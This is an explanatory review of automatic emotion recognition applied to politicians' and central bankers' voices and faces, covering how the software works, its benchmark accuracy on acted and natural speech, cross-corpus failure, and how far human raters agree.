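# Automatic emotion recognition from the voices and faces of public speakers: reliability, cross-cultural error and known failure modes

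## How software turns a voice or a face into an emotion score

Automatic emotion recognition software assigns an emotion, or a degree of emotional intensity, to an audio or video recording of a person. Its output, called an emotion score, may be a label, a number or both ("angry 0.78"). Psychologists and market researchers were among the early users. Political scientists and economists now use it on parliamentary speeches, televised debates and central bankers' press conferences, because human coders are slow and expensive and there is far more footage than they could rate.

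In an early political use of facial expression software, Tasli and Ivan (2014) analysed speeches by three candidates in Turkey's presidential election, Selahattin Demirtaş, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Ekmeleddin İhsanoğlu. The state broadcaster TRT had aired the speeches on 3 August 2014, a week before the vote. For *Turkish Presidential Elections TRT Publicity Speech Facial Expression Analysis*, they ran the videos, each 10 to 15 minutes long, through FaceReader, a commercial program from the Amsterdam company where both worked. They called this "the best possible unbiased way" to compare the candidates, short of a live debate.

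FaceReader rated the candidates' faces as mostly neutral. The non-neutral share was 32% for İhsanoğlu, 15% for Erdoğan and 6% for Demirtaş. Tasli and Ivan then dropped the neutral share and rescaled the rest to 100%. After rescaling, anger made up 82% of Erdoğan's expression and 74% of İhsanoğlu's, while happiness was Demirtaş's largest share at 50%. With the neutral share included, İhsanoğlu scored higher on anger than Erdoğan, at about 24% of his whole speech against 12%, and Demirtaş's happiness was 3%. The paper reports no check of these figures against a human viewer.

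### From a voice to class probabilities

A sound recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, which reveal little on their own. *Potential and Pitfalls of Audio as Data for Political Research* (Mestre and Ryan, 2026) describes the usual processing and applies it to every televised US presidential debate from 1960 to 2020. Software cuts the audio into overlapping frames of 20 to 40 milliseconds, short enough that the sound barely changes within one, and splits each frame into its component frequencies. From these it computes loudness, pitch and a compact summary of the spectrum called Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The mel scale adjusts frequency to match human hearing more closely, using the formula mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 200 to 300 hertz covers about 119 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 covers only about 20.

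Newer systems replace most of these hand-chosen features with a speech encoder, a neural network that learns its own features. Wav2Vec 2.0, from Facebook's AI laboratory, learns from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Mestre and Ryan's version turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which reflect a good deal about the speaker and the sound. The numbers become an emotion score only after developers train the network further on clips labelled with emotions. One model that Mestre and Ryan used had learned four classes (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral) from actors' dialogues. It labelled 75.3% of test clips from the same collection correctly, but that doesn't show how accurate it is on natural recordings.

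The last step is nearly always to convert the network's raw number for each class into a probability. A function called softmax does this by raising e to each raw number and dividing each result by their sum. Raw values of 2 for anger, 1 for neutral and 0 each for happiness and sadness become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must add up to one, even a sarcastic or bored sentence is scored as some mix of these four classes. The 0.61 is the weight that the model gives to "angry" as the label most like the ones in its training data, not a measure of how angry the speaker is.

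### From a face to an average

Face software first finds a face in a video frame, marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and straightens the crop. Tools then differ in what they estimate (Wu, Huo and colleagues, *OpenAHBU*, 2026). Some detect action units, the single muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, which describe a face without naming an emotion. Others pass the cropped image to a neural network that returns emotion classes. Many do both. The toolkit *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026) returns probabilities for neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, along with 16 action units (number 4 is a lowered brow and number 12 is a pulled-up lip corner) and one value each for arousal and valence.

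Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2018) explain in *Image as Data* that the network's early layers slide small filters, a few pixels wide, across the image and record where each one matches. Later layers combine the matches into larger shapes, and a final layer, again using softmax, turns these into one number per class. The network learns which patterns separate the labelled pictures, so nobody writes a rule that a lowered brow means anger. FaceReader falls somewhere between the two designs. According to *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, it fits about 500 landmarks to the face and feeds the result to a small network that its makers trained on more than 10,000 examples.

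A video of a speech contains thousands of frames, so researchers need a rule for combining their scores. Major and Tomašević (2023), in *The Face of Populism*, took 300 evenly spaced frames from each of 220 YouTube videos of political leaders in 15 countries, scored each on seven emotion classes and averaged the results. Ng (2024), in *Strategic Control of Facial Expressions by the Fed Chair*, sampled press conferences of the US Federal Reserve every two seconds and averaged over rolling three-minute windows. Averaging smooths out errors on single frames but loses information about timing. A mean anger score of 0.2 can come from one furious minute in five or from a low anger score in every frame of a calm speech.

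### Prompting a multimodal model

The newest method gets the score from a general-purpose model instead of an emotion classifier. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) gave such models a video clip with a written instruction that defined arousal and asked for a number from 1 to 9. These models compute a probability for every possible next token (a short piece of text), and Licht averaged the numbers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the model's single answer. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.2, "6" 0.5 and "7" 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. The scale stops at 9 because most of the models have no single token for 10.

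This approach takes little setup, and a researcher can put a careful definition straight into the instruction. However, as Licht notes, it is hard to trace which features of the clip produced the answer, and vendors can change or withdraw a model between studies. Dietrich (2026), in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the complete audio and transcript of a speech in the German parliament, and asked for freely named emotions plus arousal and valence for each of 51 segments. Scores produced this way partly reflect the speaker's words, which may help with irony but makes them a poor measure of delivery alone.

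### Categories, arousal and valence

Arousal runs from calm to agitated and valence from negative to positive, often on a scale from −1 to 1. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal but have opposite valence, so a program that detects only vocal energy will confuse them. Emotion categories are easier to report in a newspaper, but they force a choice among a few words, which may all be wrong for a weary or ironic speaker.

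Researchers sometimes convert emotion categories into dimensions such as arousal and valence, which can introduce unnoticed assumptions. Dietrich multiplied each of the eight class probabilities from a speech model, emotion2vec, by a fixed weight and added the results. For arousal, the weights were 0.75 for angry, 0 for neutral and −0.30 for sad; for valence, they were −0.75, 0 and −0.85. A segment scored as 0.6 angry, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 sad therefore gets an arousal of 0.42 and a valence of about −0.54. These scores are less certain than their decimals suggest, because the weights are based on a psychological model of felt emotion and on people's ratings of English words, and Dietrich says nobody has tested whether they carry over to spoken German politics.

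### What the score might be a score of

Suppose a finance minister rehearses an outburst against the opposition. The minister mainly feels nervous (the inner state), but wants the public to see indignation (the intended signal). The minister's brow drops and voice rises (the display), and viewers may see anger or panic (the perceived emotion). A score of "Angry 0.78" could describe the display fairly, come close to the intended signal without matching it, agree with what half the audience perceives, and be wrong about the inner state.

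Some users of these tools avoid claiming to measure feelings. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, a study that ran face software on pairs of people in video calls, limits its claim to changes in the outward appearance of the face. Tasli and Ivan, by contrast, introduced FaceReader as giving an "objective assessment" of a person's emotion. Whether an expression reveals what someone feels has to be tested in the laboratory and cannot be determined by processing the recording.

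A program learns to predict whatever its reference labels record. In an acted corpus, the label is usually the emotion the actor was told to portray, so the model learns to recover an intended signal. In a natural corpus, the label is the emotion observers thought they saw or heard. More rarely, speakers report their own feelings, which is the closest a label gets to their inner state. Labels for facial movements come from trained coders who mark action units.

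The emotion a speaker was told to act and the emotion listeners hear do not always match. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a corpus of 6,902 clips, in which 431 Italian speakers acted seven emotions and five listeners voted on each clip. A single vote matched the instruction 66.4% of the time. The most frequent vote matched it for 79.1% of clips, but for only 67% of those meant as fear. When all five listeners agreed, their choice always matched the instruction. When the winning label had just two votes and no rival tied with it, it matched in 48% of clips. Giordano and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on each type of label. The best model trained on instructions recovered instructions with an average recall (the share of clips found, averaged over the emotions) of 0.825, and the best one trained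 on majority votes recovered votes with 0.746. They stress that these scores measure different things and do not show that one model is better. When both types of model were tested on predicting votes, they performed about equally well, so for clear, acted clips the choice of training label matters less than one might expect.

The gap is much wider for people who are not acting. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of people who gave unscripted monologues and then rated their own arousal and valence. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation, where 1 means two sets of ratings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Agreement between observers' ratings and the speakers' own was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. A speech model trained on observers' ratings of podcasts predicted observers' arousal ratings of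 the monologues fairly well (0.48), but its predictions were almost unrelated to the speakers' own ratings (0.03). Most models did better on valence, at about 0.3, and one language model reached 0.8 on the monologues of greatest personal significance. That model had also selected those monologues, so the 0.8 needs an independent check.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or several raters, agree with one another. Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users say it captures. A program with fixed settings gives the same file the same score every time, which makes it perfectly reliable in one sense but doesn't show that the score is valid. Testing validity requires an outside standard. For example, Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*,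 compared the program's action units with manual coding. This tests how well the program reads facial movements, not whether it identifies what the person feels.

Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A program that rates every speech exactly two points higher than human raters do still has a perfect correlation with their ratings. Its concordance correlation is lower, because that formula also penalises differences in mean and spread.

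For ratings on a numerical scale, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the clips rather than from disagreement between raters. Its averaged form describes the mean of the panel's ratings. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the mean of ten raters has one of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81. A study can therefore report highly reliable average ratings even when any two viewers disagree badly. Licht notes that the average ratings for one set of acted clips have a value of 0.74, so 26% of their variation is noise and even a flawless program would correlate with them at only about √0.74, or 0.86.

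Kappa does a similar job for labels. Raw percentage agreement flatters a program when one label dominates, as "not angry" does in most political footage. Take 100 invented frames:

| | Rater: angry | Rater: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: angry | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Program: not angry | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The program and the rater agree on 80 of the 100 frames. But each labels 20% of frames "angry", and if they did so at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of frames. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A program that labels every frame "not angry" would also agree with this rater on 80% of frames, but its kappa would be 0. In Major and Tomašević's own check, the program matched the majority of five coders on 55.2% of images with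 a kappa of 0.311, which implies about 35% agreement by chance.

### Why public speakers are a special case

Politicians and central bankers rehearse their public appearances. Some of what shows in their voices and faces is involuntary, but, as Licht points out, they also adjust tone, posture and expression to stress a point, signal opposition or win over an audience. This is not a problem when a score measures perceived emotion, but it makes it harder to infer what speakers feel, because their job involves displaying emotions they may not have.

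Recording conditions also cause problems. Microphone placement changes the measured energy of a voice, and recording quality can shift its apparent pitch, so Mestre and Ryan advise against naively comparing speakers and prefer to compare each speaker with their own baseline. Parliamentary recordings pick up heckling and applause, and the person speaking may not be facing the camera. Major and Tomašević preferred videos with steady framing but still had to discard 17 of their 220 because the software found several faces and could not consistently tell them apart. Their results therefore describe leaders in well-lit, controlled appearances more than leaders in rowdy debates.

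To pronounce a /p/ or an /m/, a speaker presses the lips together and drops the jaw. *Listen to Your Face* (2017) identifies these movements as action units 24 and 26, which face software also reports for expressions. Even emotionally neutral speech moves the middle and lower face, according to *Multimodal Emotion Coupling via Speech-to-Facial and Bodily Gestures in Dyadic Interaction* (2025). *The dynamic mask*, a study of professional actors, corrected for articulation by measuring each performance against a neutral one. Politicians' speeches have no neutral version to compare against. Ng instead used each Federal Reserve chair's average score over all press conferences as the baseline, so that a face the software tends to score as angry is not counted as angry every time. This is sensible, but it also subtracts any real and lasting grimness in the chair's manner.

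## Benchmark tests on acted and natural recordings

A benchmark is a fixed set of recordings with reference labels, on which developers can compare their programs. A standard benchmark for emotional speech is the Berlin Database of Emotional Speech (EMO-DB), which ten actors recorded at the Technical University of Berlin in 1999. Its 535 clips cover anger, boredom, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. In *EmoBox*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ten speech encoders on 32 corpora in 14 languages, including EMO-DB. They trained a small classifier on the output of each encoder and reported the best result from four training settings. With an encoder called WavLM large, the classifier labelled 92.7% of the EMO-DB clips correctly.

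Ma and colleagues used the same encoder and the same kind of classifier on all the other corpora. The table gives the average recall for eight of them. On this measure, a program that always outputs "neutral" scores no better than chance.

| Corpus | Recordings | Speakers | Emotions | Chance | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESS | Actors, English | 2 | 7 | 14% | 99.8% |
| EMO-DB | Actors, German | 10 | 7 | 14% | 92.6% |
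| CREMA-D | Actors, English | 91 | 6 | 17% | 74.5% |
| RAVDESS | Actors, English | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 72.0% |
| EMOVO | Actors, Italian | 6 | 7 | 14% | 48.8% |
| MELD | Television, English | 304 | 7 | 14% | 28.2% |
| M3ED | Television, Mandarin | 626 | 7 | 14% | 26.6% |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts, English | 1,273 | 8 | 12.5% | 18.6% |

The classifier was barely above chance on podcasts, the only natural corpus in the table. Its plain accuracy there was 40.5%, but that figure is misleadingly high because a few emotions dominate podcast speech.

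### Why the Berlin score flatters

The recordings in EMO-DB all use the same ten German sentences. This was a reasonable design for an experiment, because the words cannot reveal the emotion if every actor reads the same line in every emotion. But every test sentence also appears in training. Dietrich listened to the clips and noticed that the actors consistently marked sadness with long pauses and anger with a staccato delivery. A network can learn how each of the ten sentences sounds when spoken in these ways, which helps little with a new sentence. Dietrich estimates that accuracy usually drops by 10 to 20 percentage points on new sentences. Accuracy on EMO-DB would still be above 70% after that drop, so repeated text explains only part of the gap between EMO-DB and podcasts.

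When scripted words give no clue to the emotion, a program can also score well by ignoring them. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open language models that accept audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, by asking them to name the emotion in clips from 35 corpora. It scored them by macro-F1, the average across emotions of F1, which combines recall with precision (for anger, the share of the program's "angry" labels that are right). Telling the models to transcribe the words first lowered macro-F1 on 22 of the 28 acted corpora for Qwen2-Audio and on 25 for Audio Flamingo 3. Qwen2-Audio's score on CREMA-D fell by 46.7 points. The same instruction raised Qwen2-Audio's score on six of the seven natural corpora, but it never raised Audio Flamingo 3's. A tool that does well on scripted lines may therefore be ignoring what people say, which is a handicap when analysing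 parliamentary speeches.

Scores also depend on the number of speakers in a corpus. TESS has two, so Ma and colleagues had to put both voices into training and test, and the 99.8% measures how well a program recognises emotions performed by two people it has already heard. EMOVO has six speakers, so they tested a classifier on each speaker after training it on the other five. Average recall was 48.8%, although both corpora are acted.

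Actors reading set sentences also tend to give exaggerated or stereotypical performances, which can bias a model trained on them, according to *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025). In VoxEmo, the labels in 24 of the 28 acted corpora record only the emotion the actor was told to portray, while those in all seven natural corpora record what listeners heard. Because the acted and natural corpora differ in several ways, the fall from 93% to 19% cannot be attributed to naturalness alone.

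A newer problem is that a general-purpose model's training data may include the test clips. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data include MELD and IEMOCAP, another common benchmark, and Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed theirs. The same doubt applies to larger multimodal models' scores on old public corpora such as RAVDESS.

### Natural speech and the Interspeech challenge

MSP-Podcast is the main attempt to build a large benchmark from people who are not acting. Busso and colleagues spent ten years on it. The final version has 409 hours of English speech in 267,905 clips from 6,007 podcasts, on subjects that include sport, crime, personal struggles and politics. Software cut the recordings into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because shorter turns give raters too little to judge and emotion can change within longer ones. At least five raters labelled each clip. Although the speech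 is natural, the team used filters to remove music, background noise and overlapping voices. They also used emotion models to pick out the more expressive passages, since ordinary conversation would have produced mostly neutral clips.

The speech research conference Interspeech held a contest on this corpus in 2025. The organisers, Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. They gave 93 research teams more than 324 hours of podcast speech and tested their systems on speakers who did not appear in the training data. The main task was to label each clip as angry, happy, sad, fearful, surprised, contemptuous, disgusted or neutral. *MATER* (2025), which describes one entry, reports that the test set had 3,200 clips divided equally among the eight emotions, so random guessing would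 be right 12.5% of the time.

The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), was right 43.2% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.4316. It combined 14 models, using a further small model that learned how much weight to give each one. Twelve of the 14 used an automatic transcript of the speech as well as the voice. On the team's internal test, the two voice-only models scored 0.394 and 0.403 and the best single model with words scored 0.440, so a good part of the score was available from the voice alone.

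Systems are improving at this task. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a macro-F1 of about 0.35 won the previous year's contest, which Goncalves, Salman and colleagues organised on similar lines (*Odyssey 2024*, 2024). The paper's single system scored just over 0.4 and beat more than 95% of the 2025 submissions. The gap between 43% and the 19% in the table above is also a reason not to read too much into any one benchmark figure, because heavier training, the use of transcripts and a correction for rare emotions roughly doubled the result on the same kind of recording.

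Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. The organisers left out clips on which the raters did not agree, which made the test easier than the podcasts themselves. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures how often raters disagree in the final corpus, using an index that is 0 when all votes fall on one emotion and 1 when they spread evenly over all nine categories. With five votes, a 2-1-1-1 split scores about 0.61. The index exceeded 0.6 for 20% of the training clips and 34% of one of the test sets. Such clips have no clearly correct label. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues got better results by training on all the votes for each clip, for example two for happiness and one for no particular emotion. When they trained on the winning label alone, F1 fell by 8% on average.

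Podium speeches, such as those to parliament, are monologues, so they may be harder to label than the average podcast. A separate study in the US National Science Foundation's repository compared conversations with monologues in MSP-Podcast. Raters chose emotion categories more consistently for the conversations, and models trained on conversations were more robust.

The 2026 contests have moved further from public speaking. Entrants to Hume AI's *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* had to predict the intensity of ten emotions in each speaker of a two-person conversation. In 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, two audio language models used without extra training did worse than the older EmoBox classifiers on all 30 corpora that allowed a comparison. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst of five prompts differed by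 more than 20 points on 11 corpora, and by 49 points on TESS. Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to what the largest models of late 2026 can do. The sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because a researcher with unlabelled political footage cannot tell which prompt works best.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

In every test so far, the training and test clips came from the same collection. Political footage never comes from the training collection, so training on one corpus and testing on another is closer to real use. Ma and colleagues did this with four English corpora: RAVDESS and SAVEE (actors, clean recordings), IEMOCAP (actors in dialogue, with crosstalk) and MELD (television, noisy). They took 240 clips from each corpus, 60 each for anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, so chance accuracy was 25%.

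The best encoder, Whisper large v3, averaged only 47% over the twelve pairings. WavLM large, which led on EMO-DB, averaged 38%. Several pairings with weaker encoders scored below chance. Whisper large v3 had reached 76% when trained and tested on RAVDESS, even though it had twice as many emotions to choose from.

These figures probably understate the drop in performance. To remove wrong labels, Ma and colleagues ran a separate emotion model, emotion2vec, over the clips and kept only those on which its answer matched the original label. This removed some mislabelled clips, but also clips that are hard for software to classify.

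Whisper large v3 transferred best between RAVDESS and SAVEE, the two clean acted sets, scoring 67% in one direction and 50% in the other. Between either of them and MELD, it scored only 36% to 47%. This drop is due to domain shift, which could come from differences in noise, acting style or accent (RAVDESS is North American, SAVEE British). The test cannot separate these causes because the corpora differ in all of them at once. A model trained on studio actors and then used to score a televised debate faces all these changes at once.

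### Faces: eight commercial classifiers against human observers

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful comparison of face software. It tests eight products and 14 human observers on the same 937 short videos. In 467 of the videos, people posed an emotion on a psychologist's instruction. In the other 470, students reacted to film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotion. The observers chose from six emotions or "no/other emotion".

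The observers picked the reference label 72% of the time. The products averaged 54%, ranging from 48% for CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo to 62% for Emotient's Facet. FaceReader, the program that Tasli and Ivan used on the Turkish candidates, reached 57%. The two best products came close to the human observers on posed clips. Most products did consistently worse on spontaneous clips, though still better than chance. The programs' mistakes resembled people's much more on posed clips than on spontaneous ones, which suggests that software and viewers reach their answers in different ways.

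The mix of emotions in the spontaneous set limits what these figures can show:

| Emotion | Posed clips | Spontaneous clips |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 78 | 3 |
| Disgust | 78 | 119 |
| Fear | 78 | 13 |
| Happiness | 78 | 196 |
| Sadness | 78 | 38 |
| Surprise | 77 | 101 |

Labelling every spontaneous clip "happiness" would have been right 42% of the time. Only three of the clips contain anger, the emotion that studies of politicians most often report. That is too few to show whether software recognises unposed anger. The spontaneous labels are also less certain than the posed ones because they rest on the unvalidated judgement of the people who built the database.

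Scoring rules also affect these results. For each clip, Dupré and colleagues converted each frame's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), added up the odds for each emotion and chose the emotion with the largest total. A probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99 and a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, so one frame at 0.99 outweighs 98 frames at 0.5. Studies of political video usually average the probabilities instead, so the same software could label the same clip differently.

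They also tested whether a program's confidence predicted its accuracy, measured as the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Human observers did significantly better than every program on both posed and spontaneous clips. Discarding low-confidence scores, a common precaution, will therefore remove some errors but may leave many confident ones in place.

Earlier tests, mostly on still photographs of posed faces, had found higher accuracy. Dupré and colleagues list 89% for FaceReader and 97% for Facet, but Facet's accuracy fell to 63% on moving faces that imitated real-life expressions. The most telling older result comes from Yitzhak and colleagues, who found that a forerunner of Facet recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%. A central banker's expressions during a press conference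 are much closer to the subtle ones.

These tests all used software from 2020 or earlier. Facet is no longer sold, and current face models may do better on the same clips. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* also points out that many researchers have tested only their own database, and that conclusions about accuracy depend on which database they used.

### Talking, turning, noise and raised voices

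Public speaking brings disturbances that the benchmarks mostly exclude. There is less evidence about these disturbances than about acting, and some of what follows is inference from how the software works.

Talking is the most constant of these problems. A candidate who promises "more pay, more police" presses the lips together four times in four words, and face software may count each press as part of an expression. Dupré and colleagues' volunteers were posing or reacting to films, so their test provides little evidence about how software handles a talking face. Averaging over many frames does not solve the problem, because the lip movements recur throughout the speech and push the average in the same direction. Subtracting the speaker's baseline, as Ng did for the Federal Reserve chairs, should remove much of the effect if the baseline also comes from speech. A baseline from silent listening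 would not help, and even with a speech baseline, a speaker who talks faster when excited would still produce a false change in the measured expression.

That comparison also did not test the effect of head position, because people faced the camera with steady heads, a plain background and adequate light. When a speaker turns to the opposition benches, one side of the face narrows in the image and one corner of the mouth may disappear. When a speaker looks down at notes, the brows appear closer to the eyes, which a program could mistake for a frown. Researchers can drop such frames, but the dropped frames are unlikely to be random, because a politician may turn away from the camera when attacking someone.

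At least one study, listed in the National Science Foundation's repository, has tested emotion recognition in noise directly. The researchers mixed speech with equally loud noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels) and trained one system to clean up the sound and recognise the emotion together. Its macro-F1 was 3.7% better than their baseline's. This shows that a clean-up stage helps a little, but not how much the noise had reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that WavLM performs well partly because its training data contained noise. Busso and colleagues filtered noise, music and overlapping speech out of MSP-Podcast, so a model trained on it gets little practice with noise or with interruptions such as heckling. Reverberation, the echo of a large chamber, smears the ends of words into the pauses, and pauses are one of the cues EMO-DB's actors used to signal sadness.

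Raised voices are perhaps the hardest case. People speak louder and at a higher pitch to carry across a hall, and anger has the same effect on the voice. Software trained on quiet studio recordings may be unable to tell the two apart. Vocal energy can also make a negative remark seem positive. Dietrich gives the example of a speech to the German parliament in which the Green politician Felix Banaszak said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"). emotion2vec classed the remark as happy, and Dietrich's conversion gave it a valence of +0.74, which he attributes to its acoustic energy. One example is little evidence of how often such errors occur. A proper test would have the same people say the same sentences in a neutral mood, at conversational and at hall-filling volume, and count how often the label changes. The corpora in the tables above cannot be used for this because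 they label emotion but not vocal effort.

### From a benchmark to a politician

Benchmark scores depend on how common each emotion is in the test, and political speech has a different mix. Suppose a program catches 70% of angry segments and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If half of a test's 1,000 segments are angry, it flags 350 correctly and 75 wrongly, so 82% of its "angry" labels are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 segments in a parliamentary debate are angry, the same program flags 70 correctly and 135 wrongly, so only 34% of its "angry" labels are right. The Interspeech test has equal shares of each emotion, which makes it fair for comparing programs but also means its 43% score does not predict accuracy on a debate.

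Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on particular speakers, which matters because most political uses of these tools compare people. Random errors cancel out over a long speech, but a consistent error about one person, such as always classifying their resting face as angry, biases the comparison. A benchmark with a thousand speakers and a few clips from each may give such a speaker almost no weight. A researcher comparing two candidates needs to know the error for each of them, and a program with a lower benchmark score could be the better choice if its errors are similar for both.

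Scores on VoxEmo's 35 corpora don't measure how well a program identifies what speakers feel, because none of the corpora has labels from speakers' reports of their own feelings. Benchmarks can rule tools out, because a program that fails on clean podcast clips is unlikely to succeed on a shouted intervention with applause over it. To show that a program works on politicians, researchers have to compare its scores with human judgements of political footage, and those judgements are a useful standard only if the raters agree with one another.

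## How far human raters agree about emotion in political speech

Researchers testing emotion software on political footage usually compare its output with the average rating, or the majority vote, of a few people who saw or heard the same clips. If those people disagree, even a good program will score poorly. The fullest study of such raters is Canadian. *The Automatic Analysis of Emotion in Political Speech Based on Transcripts*, by Cochrane, Rheault and colleagues, compared people who watched politicians speak with people who only read the words.

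### Watching and reading the same sentences

Cochrane and colleagues recorded every third Question Period, the session in which members of the House of Commons question ministers, from January 2015 to December 2017, for a total of 102 videos of about 45 minutes each. They picked ten random moments in each video and cut out the sentence under way at that point, which made 1,020 clips averaging 23 words and just under nine seconds. They chose single sentences because coders judging a long passage may attend to different parts of it. The drawback is that a real audience hears each sentence as part of an argument.

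Six doctoral students who did not know the study's hypotheses rated the clips. Three watched the videos, and three read the same sentences in Hansard, the official record, with French speeches in English translation. (Hansard lacked one sentence, which implied that ministers were taking bribes. Cochrane and colleagues suspect that the member withdrew it.) Both groups rated sentiment from 0 (very negative) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (very positive). They also rated activation, the study's word for arousal, from 0 (very subdued) through 5 (a normal state of calm) to 10 (very animated). The students had no joint training, so their scores show how far people agree without coaching.

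Cochrane and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation for each pair of coders, and treated values above about 0.4 as decent and above 0.6 as good. Coders mostly agreed with their own earlier scores when they rescored a clip. For example, the second video coder's two sets of scores had a value of 0.80 for sentiment and 0.59 for activation. Viewers agreed with one another on both sentiment and activation, as did readers, except for one pair of readers on activation.

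Viewers and readers agreed reasonably well with each other on sentiment but not on activation. The intraclass correlation between one viewer and one reader was 0.42 for sentiment and 0.06 for activation, and no viewer-reader pairing reached an acceptable value for activation.

Licht later reanalysed the ratings to find the reliability of each group's average, which is the figure that matters when the average serves as the reference label. For transcripts, the intraclass correlation was 0.937 for sentiment and 0.728 for arousal. For arousal from video, it was about 0.83. Licht also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual coders (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) and counts it as disagreement if one coder scores everything higher than another:

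| | Transcript | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.828 | 0.556 |
| Arousal | 0.368 | 0.525 |

People therefore agree more about sentiment when they read and more about arousal when they watch. Viewers had a face and a voice to interpret as well as the words, and these can conflict, so their lower agreement on sentiment doesn't mean their ratings are worse.

### One word for two kinds of arousal

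Licht also compared the viewers' average scores with the readers' across 627 sentences, and found a correlation of 0.711 for sentiment but only 0.119 for arousal. Noisy ratings would lower both correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For arousal this gives 0.119 / √(0.728 × 0.831) = 0.15, so noise explains almost none of the gap between sentiment and arousal. For sentiment it gives about 0.8, if viewers' sentiment averages are about as reliable as their arousal averages.

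The readers' average arousal ratings had a reliability of 0.73, so they agreed with one another, but on something different from what the viewers saw. This is probably because readers respond to strong words, while viewers respond to volume, pitch and gesture. For example, one member may read the word "disgraceful" from notes in a flat voice, while another may shout a question about pension forms over heckling.

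Transcript-based scores are a reasonable stand-in for how positive or negative a speech seems, but they give almost no information about how worked up the speaker appears. Multimodal models could blend the two kinds of arousal in proportions that nobody has measured.

The same difference between the two scales appears in Israeli parliamentary text. In *Unveiling Affective Polarization Trends in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), annotators rated sentences from the Knesset, and their scores correlated on average at 0.904 for valence, 0.662 for arousal and 0.675 for dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). Because most sentences in political debate are neutral, the study deliberately used a non-random sample with more extreme sentences, which tends to raise such correlations.

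### Putting a name to the emotion

Naming an emotion is harder than placing a clip on a scale. In *Acoustic/Prosodic and Lexical Correlates of Charismatic Speech*, Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2005) played eight American listeners 45 short clips of the nine candidates for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination and asked them to rate how much they agreed with 26 statements, such as "The speaker is angry". They measured agreement between listeners with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

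| Quality rated | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Accusatory | 0.512 |
| Passionate | 0.458 |
| Angry | 0.404 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.362 |
| Desperate | 0.076 |
| Trustworthy | 0.037 |

Listeners agreed moderately about energetic displays and hardly at all about desperation. Rosenberg and Hirschberg suggest that people may be reluctant to credit any politician with qualities such as reasonableness, while calling someone angry passes less judgment on them. They also set all the clips to the same volume, which removed one cue to anger, so listeners might agree more about the original recordings.

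A larger study by deVelasco, Justo and colleagues (2022), *Automatic Analysis of Emotions from the Voices/Speech in Spanish TV Debates*, used the weekly programme *La Sexta Noche* during the campaign for Spain's December 2015 general election. The researchers cut the audio into 5,500 clips of two to five seconds and dropped 1,382 that had overlapping voices, advertising or other faults, which left 4,118 clips from 238 speakers. They recruited 126 untrained people from Spain through a crowdsourcing platform. Five of them heard each clip and chose the description that fit best from a list of ten, including "angry", "annoyed/tense", "worried", "enthusiastic" and "calm/indifferent". Sadness was not an option because the team didn't expect it in a political debate.

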